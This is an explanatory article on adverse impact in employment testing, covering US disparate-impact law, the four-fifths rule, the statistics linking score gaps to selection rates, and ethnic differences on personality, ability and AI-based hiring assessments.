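# Adverse Impact of Personality and AI Assessments on Ethnic and Cultural Groups

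## Employment tests and the meaning of adverse impact

Adverse impact occurs when a hiring procedure that appears to treat all applicants alike selects one group at a substantially lower rate than another, whether or not the employer intends it. The term comes from American employment law, where lawyers call a claim based on it disparate impact, and industrial psychologists use it in much the same sense. For example, members of one ethnic group can pass a test much less often than members of another, even when everyone gets the same questions and scoring.

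The American electronics chain Best Buy used personality tests to screen applicants. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US law against job discrimination, found that these tests probably had an adverse impact by race and national origin between 2003 and 2010 (EEOC, 2018). Best Buy dropped the tests after receiving a discrimination charge. It admitted no liability but agreed to change its hiring process and report to the agency for several years.

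The EEOC published no pass rates with the agreement, so the figures here are invented. Suppose a retailer of this kind gives a questionnaire to 5,000 white applicants, of whom 3,000 pass, and 1,000 Black applicants, of whom 450 pass. Nobody at the company looks at anyone's race, but 60% of the white applicants go on to an interview, compared with 45% of the Black applicants. Whether the retailer has done anything wrong depends on whether the scores predict good work in the shop, and on whether some other test would predict it as well with a smaller gap.

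### The tools

Applicants taking a personality questionnaire rate how well statements such as "I finish what I start" describe them. The scorer adds up the answers to related statements to get a score for each trait. Most such tests measure the Big Five, the broad traits of extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability and openness. An employer can set a minimum score on one trait or combine several trait scores into a weighted total for the job. Tests for retail jobs are often narrower. Good Morning America described a 50-question test from the software company Kronos that was meant to predict whether an applicant would be friendly and communicate well with customers. Applicants answer these questions knowing that getting the job depends on their answers.

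A game-based assessment measures how candidates behave instead of asking them to describe themselves. In one well-known type of game, the player pumps up a virtual balloon, earning a little money with each pump and losing it if the balloon bursts. The number of pumps serves as a measure of appetite for risk. The vendor pymetrics built its product on similar games from neuroscience research. *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?* (2019), a British analysis of automated hiring, describes the scoring. Each game yields between one and ten measurements, and the software converts these into cognitive, social and emotional traits, then combines the results into one score for fit to the role. According to *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), games and video assessments are among the most common and fastest-growing forms of algorithmic screening.

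In an automated video interview, the applicant answers set questions alone on camera. Software turns the recording into numerical measures of the applicant's word choice, speaking speed and, in some systems, facial movements. A machine-learning model then converts these measures into a rating. Developers often train the model on past interviews that human raters have scored. The model will then reproduce the raters' judgements fairly well, including any mistakes they made about accents or manner.

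Language models, the technology behind chatbots, are the newest of these tools. A recruiter gives the model a job description and an application and asks it for a score or a shortlist. The model's makers trained it mostly on general text, not on the records of people who did the job. It has no fixed scoring key, and rewording the request can change the score.

### Measuring a gap

The same few measures apply to all of these tools. The examples in the table use the invented retailer. The standard deviation, which appears twice, measures how widely scores spread around their average.

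| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | The share of a group's applicants who pass a stage or are hired | 450 of 1,000 Black applicants pass: 45% |
| Impact ratio | A group's selection rate divided by that of the reference group, usually the group with the highest rate | 45% ÷ 60% = 0.75 |
| Four-fifths rule | The rule of thumb that an impact ratio below 0.80 is evidence of adverse impact | 0.75 falls short; 480 passes instead of 450 would have reached 0.80 |
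| Standardized mean difference (d) | The difference between two groups' average scores, divided by the standard deviation within groups | Averages of 50 and 46.2, standard deviation 10: d = 0.38 |
| Validity | How well scores predict job performance, usually given as a correlation | At 0.20, applicants who score one standard deviation above average perform, on average, 0.20 standard deviations above average |

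Selection rates and impact ratios depend on where the employer sets the pass mark, so the standardized mean difference, which doesn't, is more useful for comparing tests. The retailer's numbers are consistent with each other. If scores follow a bell curve, a pass mark of about 47.5 lets through 60% of a group that averages 50 and 45% of a group that averages 46.2. Validity is a separate matter, because a test can predict performance well or badly whatever the gap between groups.

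A gap in test scores does not necessarily change who gets hired. In *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, Autor and Scarborough (2004) studied a retail firm whose 1,363 stores switched in 1999 and 2000 from paper applications to computerised ones that included a personality test. They found that minority applicants did significantly worse on the test, but that introducing it had no measurable effect on minority hiring. The study compared the test with the stores' earlier, informal screening, which may well have had a gap of its own, so the result doesn't show that the firm hired from all groups at equal rates.

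### Griggs and the four-fifths rule

The legal idea behind these measures goes back to a lawsuit by workers at a North Carolina power station. Until 1965 the Duke Power Company openly confined Black workers at its Dan River plant to the Labor Department, where the best-paid job paid less than the worst-paid job in the four operating departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which outlawed race discrimination in employment, took effect on July 2, 1965. That day the company began requiring new employees outside the Labor Department to pass two aptitude tests as well as hold a high-school diploma. It later let existing workers without a diploma transfer to better jobs if they passed tests of general intelligence and mechanical comprehension. The pass marks were near the national median for high-school graduates, so about half of all graduates would have failed. Thirteen of the plant's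 fourteen Black employees sued.

The lower courts found no intent to discriminate in Duke Power's diploma and test requirements. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court did not dispute that finding but still ruled for the workers. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Civil Rights Act also prohibits practices that are "fair in form, but discriminatory in operation", unless the employer can show that they relate to job performance (opinion reproduced by FindLaw). Duke Power could not show this because it had never seriously studied whether the diploma or the tests predicted job performance, and employees who had neither finished school nor taken the tests continued to do the work satisfactorily.

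The Court's evidence of the disparity was rough. It cited the 1960 census, in which 34% of white men in North Carolina had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. Treating the diploma as the test gives an impact ratio of 0.35. The Court also cited pass rates of 58% for white and 6% for Black test-takers, but these came from another EEOC case, not from Duke Power. The employer in that case used a battery that included the same two tests.

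*Griggs* did not specify how large a disparity had to be. The EEOC, the Civil Service Commission, and the Departments of Labor and Justice set a threshold in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). Under the Guidelines, the agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller gap can count if it is statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged a group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. If 5 of 10 white applicants and 3 of 10 Black applicants pass, the impact ratio is 0.60, but one more Black applicant passing would raise it to 0.80, so analysts usually add a significance test. The agencies use the rule to decide where to look, and a ratio below 0.80 does not by itself make a test illegal. National Law Review reports that the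 EEOC is now moving to rescind its part of the Guidelines, but employers and researchers still calculate the ratio.

A disparate impact case has three steps. First, the applicants, or an agency acting for them, must show a disparity, such as the retailer's 60% against 45%. The employer must then show that the test is job-related and that the business needs it, for example with data in which sales staff who scored higher also sold more. If the employer does so, the applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an alternative that would have served its legitimate interests without the disparity, according to the EEOC's summary of the statute.

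In practice, much of the argument is about whether a test is job-related, and the EEOC and its partner agencies were strict about what counts as evidence. They ruled out a test's general reputation, assumptions based on its name, promotional literature, and testimonials from sellers and users. For example, calling a test "Conscientiousness" doesn't prove that it measures anything a shop needs. The agencies set no minimum correlation with job performance, but warned that they would look closely at a test with a low correlation and a large adverse impact, even if a large study found the correlation statistically significant.

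### Adverse impact, test bias and disparate treatment

People who call a test biased may mean that its pass rates are unequal, that its scores mislead, or that the employer used it unfairly. Adverse impact concerns only outcomes, such as pass rates. Test bias occurs when the same score means different things for different groups, so that people with equal scores differ systematically by group in the trait or in later performance. Disparate treatment is treating a person differently because of a protected characteristic such as race. Any of the three can occur without the others.

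Suppose a hospital in Hamburg gives every applicant for a nursing job the same German test. If 90% of native speakers and 45% of recent immigrants pass, the impact ratio is 0.50. Suppose also that the test measures German equally well in both groups, and that nurses who would fail it make more mistakes with patients. The adverse impact is severe, but the test isn't biased and the hospital has treated everyone the same.

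Suppose the members of one group describe themselves modestly on a conscientiousness questionnaire, and so score 3 points lower than equally conscientious people from other groups. If they are also 3 points more conscientious on average, the two differences cancel, average scores and pass rates are equal, and there is no adverse impact. The test is still biased, because when a modest applicant and an applicant from another group have the same score, the modest one is usually more conscientious. Checking only the pass rates would not reveal this bias. It also falls outside the 1978 Guidelines' definition of an unfair procedure, which covers only cases where one group characteristically scores lower without a matching difference in job performance.

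Disparate treatment can occur without adverse impact. For example, an employer might set the pass mark at 55 for Asian applicants and 50 for everyone else. If the Asian applicants average 5 points more, with the same spread, both groups pass at the same rate. But an Asian applicant who scores 52 would fail with a score that is high enough for anyone else. The EEOC and its partners said in 1978 that an employer cannot impose a test on one group when others did not have to meet the same standard, however well the test predicts performance. The same reasoning counts against the most obvious remedy for adverse impact, which is to lower the pass mark for the group that fails more often.

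The pymetrics games do not overtly contain demographic information, and the company tries to remove group disparities from each model it produces. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* nevertheless found adverse impact against Black applicants in about one position in ten. This does not establish whether the scores are biased, which would require comparing how applicants with equal scores from each group went on to perform. Critics of a test often mistake adverse impact for proof of bias, and vendors sometimes answer a complaint about adverse impact with evidence that the test is unbiased, which does not refute the complaint.

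### Which groups?

Calculating an impact ratio requires sorting applicants into groups, and there is no neutral way to do this. Under the 1978 Guidelines, American employers keep records for Black, American Indian, Asian, Hispanic and non-Hispanic white applicants. According to *What does it mean to solve the problem of discrimination in hiring?*, pymetrics used eight categories, including Middle Eastern and mixed race, when it tested its games for racial disparities. An applicant of Lebanese descent would ordinarily count as white in the employer's records but as Middle Eastern under pymetrics's categories.

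Ethnic categories differ even more between countries. The 2021 census of England and Wales offered 19 ethnic groups, including Roma and Arab. French law mostly bars employers from recording ethnicity. German statisticians have long counted people by migration background, meaning whether they or a parent lacked German citizenship at birth. An American result for "Hispanic" or "Asian" applicants therefore has no direct counterpart in most other countries. The legal terms differ too, and European lawyers call the legal wrong indirect discrimination. *Adverse Impact in Personnel Selection* reports that public concern over discrimination against women and minorities had grown markedly in Europe by the early 1990s.

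Combining ethnic groups into one category can hide a disparity between them. Suppose 300 of 500 Asian applicants pass a test, the same 60% rate as white applicants, so the impact ratio between the two groups is 1.0. If 400 of the Asian applicants are of Indian descent and pass at 65%, while 100 are of Vietnamese descent and pass at 40%, the impact ratio for the Vietnamese group relative to the Indian group is 0.62.

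Culture is broader than these categories because it also includes language, migration and nationality. Two applicants may both tick "Hispanic" when one grew up in Texas speaking English and the other arrived from Guatemala at thirty. The second may misunderstand an idiom in a questionnaire, have an accented answer misread by speech software, or come from a place where praising oneself to a stranger is bad manners. A multinational company that uses one questionnaire in thirty countries faces the same difficulties between nationalities. American law covers some of these differences, since Title VII applies to national origin as well as race, and the charge against Best Buy cited both. However, an employer who records only the categories in the Guidelines can compare Hispanic with white applicants but cannot tell whether people who learned English as adults fail more often than people who grew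 up with it.

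## How a gap in average scores becomes a gap in hiring rates

For any two groups, the impact ratio depends mainly on how far apart their average scores are and how high the employer sets the pass mark. The same test can therefore satisfy the four-fifths rule at one company and fail it badly at another that sets a higher pass mark.

The usual calculation assumes that scores in both groups follow a bell curve (the normal distribution) with the same spread. Measure scores in standard deviations from the reference group's average, so that the reference group averages 0 and the other group averages −d. Write Φ(x) for the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its centre. If everyone above a cut-off c passes, then:

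- reference group's selection rate = 1 − Φ(c)
- other group's selection rate = 1 − Φ(c + d)
- impact ratio = [1 − Φ(c + d)] ÷ [1 − Φ(c)]

The cutoff is c standard deviations above the reference group's average. The other group's average is d lower, so the cutoff is c + d above it, and that group's pass rate is 1 − Φ(c + d). If half the reference group passes, c is 0. With d = 0.2, the other group's rate is then 1 − Φ(0.2), or 42.1%, and the impact ratio is 0.84. If only a tenth of the reference group passes, c is 1.28, the other group's rate is 6.9%, and the ratio is 0.69.

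| d | 90% of reference group passes | 50% passes | 10% passes | 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| 1.0 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

*Decision aids for addressing the validity-adverse impact trade-off* (Sackett, De Corte and Lievens, 2009) has a fuller table. A few of its figures differ from these by hundredths because its ratios are calculated from rounded rates.

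The ratio drops below 0.80 at a d of about 0.70 when 90% of the reference group passes, about 0.25 when half passes, and about 0.12 when 10% passes. Psychologists ordinarily call a d of 0.2 small, and it makes little difference near the average. If two groups of equal size differ by that much, there are 98 members of the lower-scoring group for every 100 members of the reference group at the reference group's average score. At the score that only 10% of the reference group exceeds, there are 76 for every 100, and at the score that only 1% exceeds, there are 62. A selective employer hires only from the high scores, where the lower-scoring group is most underrepresented.

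### Hires and rejections

Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, compare an employer that hires 2% of white and 1.5% of Black applicants with one that hires 90% and 73%. The first employer's ratio of hiring rates is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. The second employer's is 0.81, which passes, although its rates differ by 17 percentage points and the first employer's differ by half a point. If scores in each group follow a bell curve, the gap in average scores (d) is about 0.12 at the employer that fails and 0.67 at the one that passes.

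By rejection rate, the less selective employer has the larger relative gap, the reverse of the result for hiring rates. It rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, so a Black applicant is 2.7 times as likely to be rejected. The selective employer rejects 98.5% and 98%, which is almost the same. *Race and Mortality Revisited* (Scanlan, 2014) gives the general rule that the rarer an outcome is, the larger the relative difference between groups in experiencing it tends to be, and the smaller the relative difference in avoiding it.

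Lowering a pass mark therefore narrows the relative gap in pass rates but widens the relative gap in failure rates. In an example from Amstat News' *Misunderstanding of Statistics Leads to Misguided Law Enforcement Policies*, 20% of the advantaged group and 37% of the disadvantaged group fail at first, and 5% and 13% fail after the pass mark is lowered. The impact ratio improves from 0.79 to 0.92, while the ratio of failure rates worsens from 1.85 to 2.6. Someone could cite the pass rates to argue that the change helped or the failure rates to argue that it hurt, but the gap in scores is the same before and after, and all four rates fit a constant d of about 0.5.

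### Combining several tests

Employers often add several scores together, and the gap in the total is usually larger than people expect. Suppose an employer puts each test on a scale with a standard deviation of 1 within groups, multiplies test i by a weight wᵢ, and adds up the results. If rᵢⱼ is the correlation between tests i and j within groups, the gap in the total is

d(total) = Σ wᵢdᵢ ÷ √(Σ wᵢ² + 2 Σ wᵢwⱼrᵢⱼ)

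where the last sum counts each pair of tests once. Sackett and Ellingson published formulas for equal and unequal weights in 1997, along with tables that Sackett and colleagues reproduce.

If a reasoning test with d = 1 and a personality test with d = 0 are uncorrelated and equally weighted, their total has a d of 0.71, which is higher than the average of the two, 0.5. When each test has a standard deviation of 1, the gap in the total is 1 point and the standard deviation of the total is √2, or 1.41. Dividing 1 by 1.41 gives 0.71. The standard deviation is less than 2 because people who do well on one test often score only about average on the other. With half the reference group passing, the impact ratio rises from 0.32 for the reasoning test alone to 0.48 for the total, compared with 0.62 for a d of 0.5.

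A positive correlation between the tests widens the spread of the total, which lowers d to 0.58 at a correlation of 0.5. Adding more uncorrelated tests with no gap also lowers d, but by less each time, to 0.58 with a third test, 0.50 with a fourth and 0.45 with a fifth. Combining tests can also produce a larger gap than either test has alone. For example, two uncorrelated tests with d of 0.6 and 0.4 give a total with d = 0.71.

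The gap in total scores depends heavily on how the tests are weighted. Giving the personality test three times the weight of the reasoning test cuts d to 0.32, and the opposite weighting gives 0.95. The weights also change how well the total predicts performance. *Adverse Impact and Predictive Efficiency of Various Predictor Combinations* (1997) compared many such totals. Adding tests with small gaps to one with a large gap shrank the overall gap substantially, but most combinations still failed the four-fifths rule.

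### Hiring in stages

Most applicants face several hurdles, such as a questionnaire, then a video interview, then a manager. A group's overall selection rate is the product of its rates at each stage, so the impact ratios also multiply, as long as each stage's ratio is calculated only from the people who reached that stage. Three stages with a ratio of 0.85 each would all satisfy the four-fifths rule, but the whole process would have a ratio of 0.61.

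A lenient early screen has little adverse impact on its own. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* reports that 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants passed the pymetrics games, a ratio of 0.90. If those rates came from a single normally distributed score, the groups' averages would differ by about 0.15 standard deviations, and a cutoff that passed only the top 10% of white applicants would lower the ratio to 0.77.

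The mild screen's ratio can also be misleading if the employer uses the same score again later. Suppose d is 0.5 and the first stage passes 90% of the reference group. The employer then ranks those who pass by the same score and hires from the top until it has hired 10% of all reference-group applicants. The ratio is 0.87 for the first stage, 0.43 for the ranking, and 0.37 for the whole process, the same as it would be without the first stage. Raghavan and Kim warn that an early screening tool can pass a statistical test even though its rankings cause harm later in the process.

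New York City's fire department used its written entry exams first as a pass/fail screen and then to rank the applicants who passed. The federal government challenged both practices. The judge found that the exams screened out Black and Hispanic applicants at a significantly higher rate than white ones, according to the Justice Department's *United States V. City Of New York FDNY Employment Discrimination Case*.

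When the stages use different tests, each screen changes the score gaps among the applicants who reach the next one. *Predicting adverse impact and mean criterion performance in multistage selection* (De Corte, Lievens and Sackett, 2006) works through an example using gaps and correlations from earlier research. The employer keeps 60% of applicants based on biodata (questions about background and experience), keeps half of those based on a combination of cognitive ability and conscientiousness, and hires a third of the remainder after a structured interview. The expected ratios of Black to white selection rates at the three stages are 0.80, 0.43 and 0.93, which multiply to 0.32. Most of the disparity arises at the second stage, because white applicants score much higher on average on the ability test.

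The interview seems to have little adverse impact in this example, partly because the earlier stages had already removed a larger share of Black applicants. Those who remained stood further above their group's average in interview skills than the remaining white applicants did. White candidates would score 0.23 standard deviations higher in the interview if all applicants took it, but the gap is only 0.06 among those who get that far. In conscientiousness, white applicants began 0.09 ahead and ended the second stage 0.28 behind, because a Black applicant with a middling ability score needed high conscientiousness to pass. An employer that measures a gap only among finalists will therefore tend to underestimate it for applicants as a whole.

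This also affects the order in which tests should come. Giving the test with the largest gap first can lead to a smaller gap in hiring rates, even though fewer people would have to take that test if it came last. De Corte and colleagues compared both orders for an ability test with d = 1.00 and an interview with d = 0.23 that predicted performance equally well. With 45% passing at each stage, the expected ratio was 0.31 when the ability test came first and 0.27 when the interview did, and the people hired were expected to perform about equally well under either order. Putting the ability test first shrank the interview gap to 0.06, while putting the interview first barely changed the ability gap.

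The advantage disappears if the two tests are uncorrelated, and it can reverse if the employer applies the ability test more strictly than the interview. *Multi-stage selection strategies* (1996), an earlier simulation of 14 selection rules, also found that the results depended on how strict each stage was, and concluded that no simple rule was adequate.

The ratio also depends on the mix of applicants. An employer with a fixed number of vacancies hires the highest scorers until the jobs are full, so c depends on how many people from each group applied. De Corte and Lievens (2005) give the equation for finding c in *The risk of adverse impact in selections based on a test*. The mix usually has a modest effect on the ratio. With d = 0.5 and jobs for a tenth of all applicants, the ratio is 0.38 if the lower-scoring group makes up a tenth of the pool and 0.41 if it makes up half.

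Recruitment can have a larger effect because it changes the gap in average scores itself. Suppose 45 of 100 Black applicants pass a test, compared with 60% of white applicants, for a ratio of 0.75. The employer then advertises more widely and attracts another 200 Black applicants, of whom 60 pass. The number of Black applicants who pass rises from 45 to 105, but their pass rate falls to 35% and the ratio to 0.58. Under the 1978 Guidelines, special recruiting can be taken into account when a low ratio is judged.

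### When the highest score isn't the best

Some employers prefer applicants who score in the middle range on a trait over those who score highest, for example sales staff who are outgoing but not domineering. Others look for applicants whose profile resembles that of their current staff. In both cases, the spread of a group's scores can affect its hiring rate as much as the average does, or more.

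Suppose an employer accepts anyone who scores within half a standard deviation of the reference group's average. That range includes 38% of the reference group. If a second group has the same spread but an average 0.3 standard deviations lower (d = 0.3), its impact ratio is 0.96, and the ratio doesn't fall to 0.80 until d reaches about 0.7. But a group with the same average and a standard deviation 30% larger has a ratio of 0.78, because more of its members fall outside the range at both ends, which a comparison of average scores would not reveal.

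Resemblance scoring commonly takes the difference between the applicant's score and the target on each trait, squares it, and adds up the squares. On one trait, a group with average m and standard deviation s has an average squared distance of s² + (m − t)² from a target t. If current staff come mostly from the reference group, the target will probably lie near that group's average. If the target equals that average and the reference group's standard deviation is 1, the reference group's average squared distance is 1. It is 1.09 for a group with the same spread and an average 0.3 lower, and 1.69 for a group with the same average and a 30% larger spread.

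These differences add up across traits. Suppose the employer accepts the half of the reference group closest to the target, and the other group has the same averages but a 20% larger spread. The impact ratio is then 0.85 with one trait and 0.61 with five uncorrelated traits.

### Where the normal model fails

Even with a single high cut-off, the ordinary calculation can be wrong if the groups' scores are not equally spread. If two groups have the same average (so d is zero) but one has a standard deviation 10% smaller, that group's pass rate is only 0.77 times the reference group's when a tenth of the reference group passes. But the assumption of equal spread is often reasonable. De Corte and Lievens consider the normal model adequate in many cases for general ability tests taken by unscreened applicants. Autor and Scarborough found nearly identical variances among white, Black and Hispanic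 applicants on their retailer's personality test.

The model is less reliable when an earlier screen has removed the lowest scorers, or when many applicants describe themselves so favourably that their scores bunch near the maximum. In the second case, a strict cut-off may be impossible without some other way to break ties.

The formula gives the ratio for an unlimited supply of applicants, so the ratio in a small applicant pool can differ from it by chance. De Corte and Lievens consider 240 majority and 60 minority students competing for 30 places. If the two groups had the same average score, the ratio would still fall below 0.80 about 24% of the time. With d = 0.5, it would be 0.80 or more about 11% of the time, even though the formula gives a ratio below 0.40.

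The formula also assumes that the test alone decides who is hired. On the test that Autor and Scarborough studied, Black applicants scored 0.19 and Hispanic applicants 0.12 standard deviations below white applicants, and the stores hired about 9% of all applicants. Hiring strictly by score would have meant hiring Black applicants at roughly 0.70 times the white rate and Hispanic applicants at roughly 0.80 times. Yet minority hiring did not measurably change when the stores introduced the test. The company strongly discouraged managers from hiring anyone who scored in the bottom quarter, but managers still interviewed applicants and made the decisions themselves. Autor and Scarborough argue that managers' informal judgements had already reflected the same differences between applicants, so managers learned little from the test about any group as a whole. An employer therefore needs to know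 the gap in its existing hiring process, as well as the gap on the test, to predict how a new test will affect hiring.

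## Ethnic differences in personality test scores

Personality tests usually show small gaps between American racial groups, and some of those gaps favour minority applicants. The main evidence is *Group Differences in Personality*, a meta-analysis by Foldes, Duehr and Ones (2008) that combined more than 700 standardised differences (d) from comparisons among white, Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian people. It covered the Big Five traits and their facets, which are narrower traits such as sociability within extraversion. Foldes and colleagues concluded that most differences were negligible and unlikely to cause adverse impact, but that some facets showed moderate differences between some groups.

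The table lists some of their results. *Gender and race differences on incentivized personality measures* (McGee and McGee, 2025) quotes the comparisons with white people on whole traits. The rest come from *Adverse impact on personality and work sample tests* (2008), a blog post that selected some of the largest and most robust differences, so the typical gap is smaller than the table suggests.

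| Trait or facet | Higher average | Lower average | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | Asian | White | 0.63 |
| Emotional stability | Black | Asian | 0.58 |
| Extraversion | Black | Asian | 0.41 |
| Even-temperedness (a facet of emotional stability) | White | Asian | 0.38 |
| Sociability (a facet of extraversion) | Hispanic | Black | 0.30 |
| Self-esteem (a facet of emotional stability) | Hispanic | White | 0.25 |
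| Conscientiousness | Hispanic | White | 0.20 |
| Conscientiousness | Black | White | 0.17 |
| Emotional stability | White | Asian | 0.16 |
| Openness | Asian | White | 0.11 |
| Extraversion | White | Asian | 0.07 |

On these figures, screening only for conscientiousness would be more likely to have an adverse impact on white applicants than on Black or Hispanic ones. With the gap of 0.20 between Hispanic and white applicants, the screening would satisfy the four-fifths rule if half of the Hispanic applicants passed, but not if only a tenth did. With a gap of 0.38, like the one in even-temperedness, it would fail the rule even if half of the higher-scoring group passed, because the ratio of the groups' pass rates would be 0.70.

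The rows aren't fully consistent. If Asian people average 0.16 below white people in emotional stability, and Black people average 0.58 above Asian people, then Black people should average about 0.42 above white people. But Foldes and colleagues name emotional stability as a trait that could cause adverse impact against Black applicants. The most likely explanation is that each comparison averages a different set of studies, with different questionnaires and people. Employers therefore have reason not to put much weight on the exact size of any one gap.

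*Group differences in personality*, an online summary of the meta-analysis, counts 44 questionnaires in the data and lists the combinations that Foldes and colleagues flagged as a possible concern:

| Applicants who could lose out | Traits and facets |
|---|---|
| Black | Emotional stability, anxiety, extraversion, sociability |
| Asian | Emotional stability, even-temperedness, extraversion, dominance, sociability, conscientiousness |
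| Hispanic | Sociability |
| American Indian | Emotional stability, extraversion |
| White | Conscientiousness and its facets (achievement, cautiousness, order), extraversion, self-esteem |

Extraversion is listed for four of the five groups. This is possible because a group can score below one group and above another, so the result depends on who else applies. The result also depends on the pass mark, so the list shows possible problems but can't be used to predict what any one employer will find.

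Groups can differ on a facet of a trait without differing on the whole trait, because adding facets together dilutes or cancels their gaps. Suppose a trait has five facets that correlate 0.4 with each other, and one group scores 0.40 standard deviations lower on a single facet and the same on the rest. By the formula for combining tests, the gap in the whole trait is only 0.11. If the group also scored 0.40 higher on another facet, the gap would vanish. An employer that reads that extraversion and emotional stability are unlikely to cause adverse impact therefore can't assume the same of a test of "sociability" or "even temper". McGee and McGee describe a real case, involving sex rather than race, in which Powell and colleagues (2011) found that some facets of extraversion and conscientiousness could have an adverse impact on women applying to an oil refinery, while the broad traits showed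 little sign of one.

These group averages are poor predictors of an individual's score. If scores are normally distributed, a randomly chosen member of the lower-scoring group outscores a randomly chosen member of the other group 44% of the time when d = 0.20, and 39% of the time when d = 0.38. In two groups of equal size, a d of 0.20 means that group membership accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. The same gap can still produce a low impact ratio when thousands of people apply for a few jobs.

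### Larger gaps on ability tests

Cognitive ability tests, which measure reasoning with words, numbers or shapes, produce much larger ethnic gaps than personality tests. The meta-analysis *Ethnic Group Differences in Cognitive Ability in Employment and Educational Settings* reports a difference of about one standard deviation between Black and white applicants for corporate jobs in the United States, but also reports that a single figure hides a lot of variation.

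British gaps are smaller and vary widely within the usual ethnic categories. *General mental ability testing and adverse impact in the United Kingdom* (2024) combined scores from 23 selection tests that more than two million people took between 2000 and 2020. Black test-takers averaged 0.65 standard deviations below white ones and Asian test-takers 0.33 below. If half the white applicants pass, those gaps give impact ratios of 0.52 and 0.74. The Asian figure combines Chinese test-takers, who averaged 0.15 above white ones, with Indian (0.17 below), Pakistani (0.49 below) and Bangladeshi (0.55 below) test-takers. People of mixed ethnicity averaged 0.14 below.

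The same study explains why American gaps should not be assumed to hold in Britain, or British gaps in the United States. Most Black Britons descend from African and West Indian migrants who arrived within the last three generations and were better educated than average, while most Black Americans descend from enslaved people. "Asian" usually means South Asian in Britain and more often includes East Asians in the United States. These points apply at least as strongly to personality, where the gaps are smaller and could reverse if the categories included different people.

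*Adverse impact on personality and work sample tests* reports a meta-analysis by Roth, Bobko, McFarland and Buster of work samples, in which applicants perform a piece of the job. The average Black-white gap was 0.73, with gaps of 0.76 for technical tasks and 0.21 for role-plays. Gaps tended to be larger on exercises that required more reasoning and job knowledge, while exercises that tested social skills had gaps closer to those on personality tests.

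*Hispanic and Asian performance on selection procedures* reviews 12 common procedures, and its estimates of Hispanic-white and Asian-white differences often differ from earlier ones. It also gives the first meta-analytic estimates for these groups on many procedures, including tests of physical ability. Bobko and Roth (2013) also found confusion over the correct values for Black-white differences. They note that many factors that distort estimates of validity also distort d.

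Random error in the scores also distorts d. It widens the spread within each group, so the observed d equals the true d multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability, which is the share of score variation that isn't random. A true gap of 0.30 appears as 0.25 on a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.70. The smaller figure is the relevant one for adverse impact because employers select on observed scores. But a longer, more reliable version of the questionnaire would show a larger gap for the same applicants.

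### Answering with a job at stake

McGee and McGee point out that only 14% of the database in the meta-analysis by Foldes and colleagues came from samples of people with an incentive to look good, such as job applicants, which is a more serious weakness for this purpose. The British ability scores, by contrast, come from tests that people took to get into a job or a course. Applicants have an obvious reason to exaggerate on a personality questionnaire that people answering one for a researcher mostly lack. Psychologists call this faking, although it may only mean choosing "strongly agree" over "agree".

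Faking could narrow or widen the score gaps between groups. Scores have a ceiling, so people who start lower have more room to raise theirs, and the lower-scoring group should catch up if everyone fakes in the same way. But groups may also differ in how much they exaggerate or in what they think an employer wants to hear. Faking could then create a gap between groups that answer alike when nothing is at stake.

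McGee and McGee tested this with 474 undergraduates at Simon Fraser University in Canada, who each took the same Big Five questionnaire twice. The first time, they had nothing to gain from their answers. About a week later, they read a job advertisement and took the questionnaire again, along with an intelligence test, knowing that the person in each group of four who best met the hiring criteria would receive a $25 bonus. Comparing each student's two sets of answers separates the effect of the incentive from differences between job applicants and research volunteers.

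The students were not told to fake, and each saw one of three versions of an advertisement for a client services representative. The version that 167 students saw used words such as "outgoing" to show that the employer wanted an extravert. Another 160 saw a version that asked for an introvert, with words such as "contemplative" and "reserved". The remaining 147 saw a version that gave no hint about personality.

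The sample was 49% East Asian and 23% white. The other 28% included Indian, Pakistani, Black and Latino students, whom McGee and McGee had to treat as one group. The table combines the results for the three advertisements. A negative number means that the group scored lower than white students.

| Trait | East Asian, nothing at stake | East Asian, bonus at stake | Other non-white, nothing at stake | Other non-white, bonus at stake |
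|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | −0.45 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 0.08 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | −0.32 | 0.30 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.14 | −0.48 | 0.02 | −0.30 |
| Openness | −0.56 | −0.23 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Emotional stability | −0.35 | −0.39 | −0.20 | −0.39 |

Conscientiousness shows most clearly what happened. White students raised their average by about 18 points, from 65 to 83. East Asian students started a point higher, at 66, but gained only 13 points and finished at 79. Every group improved its scores, and white students improved theirs more. (The extraversion row is harder to interpret because two of the advertisements pulled in opposite directions.)

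The catching-up effect appeared between men and women. Women's deficit in emotional stability shrank from 0.40 to 0.12, and their lead of 0.29 in agreeableness disappeared. The effect was inconsistent for ethnic groups. When the advertisement asked for an extravert, the East Asian gap in extraversion narrowed from 0.60 to 0.23 and the gap in openness almost closed, but the gap in agreeableness grew from 0.14 to 0.61. Every new racial gap that appeared under incentives put the minority group at a disadvantage. In one case, this was because students in the mixed non-white group scored as more extraverted than white students when the advertisement asked for an introvert.

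McGee and McGee then calculated what would happen if employers hired on these scores, assuming normal distributions. Five traits and three advertisements gave them 15 comparisons for each group, and they counted those in which hiring would violate the four-fifths rule even if the employer selected more than half of the white applicants. With the incentive, there were 10 violations for East Asian students and 7 for other non-white students. The incentive increased the count much more for the second group. On the answers students gave with nothing at stake, there would already have been 9 violations for East Asian students, but only one for the other group. Six of the nine East Asian violations persisted under the incentive, three disappeared and four new ones appeared. For the other group, six of the seven violations were new.

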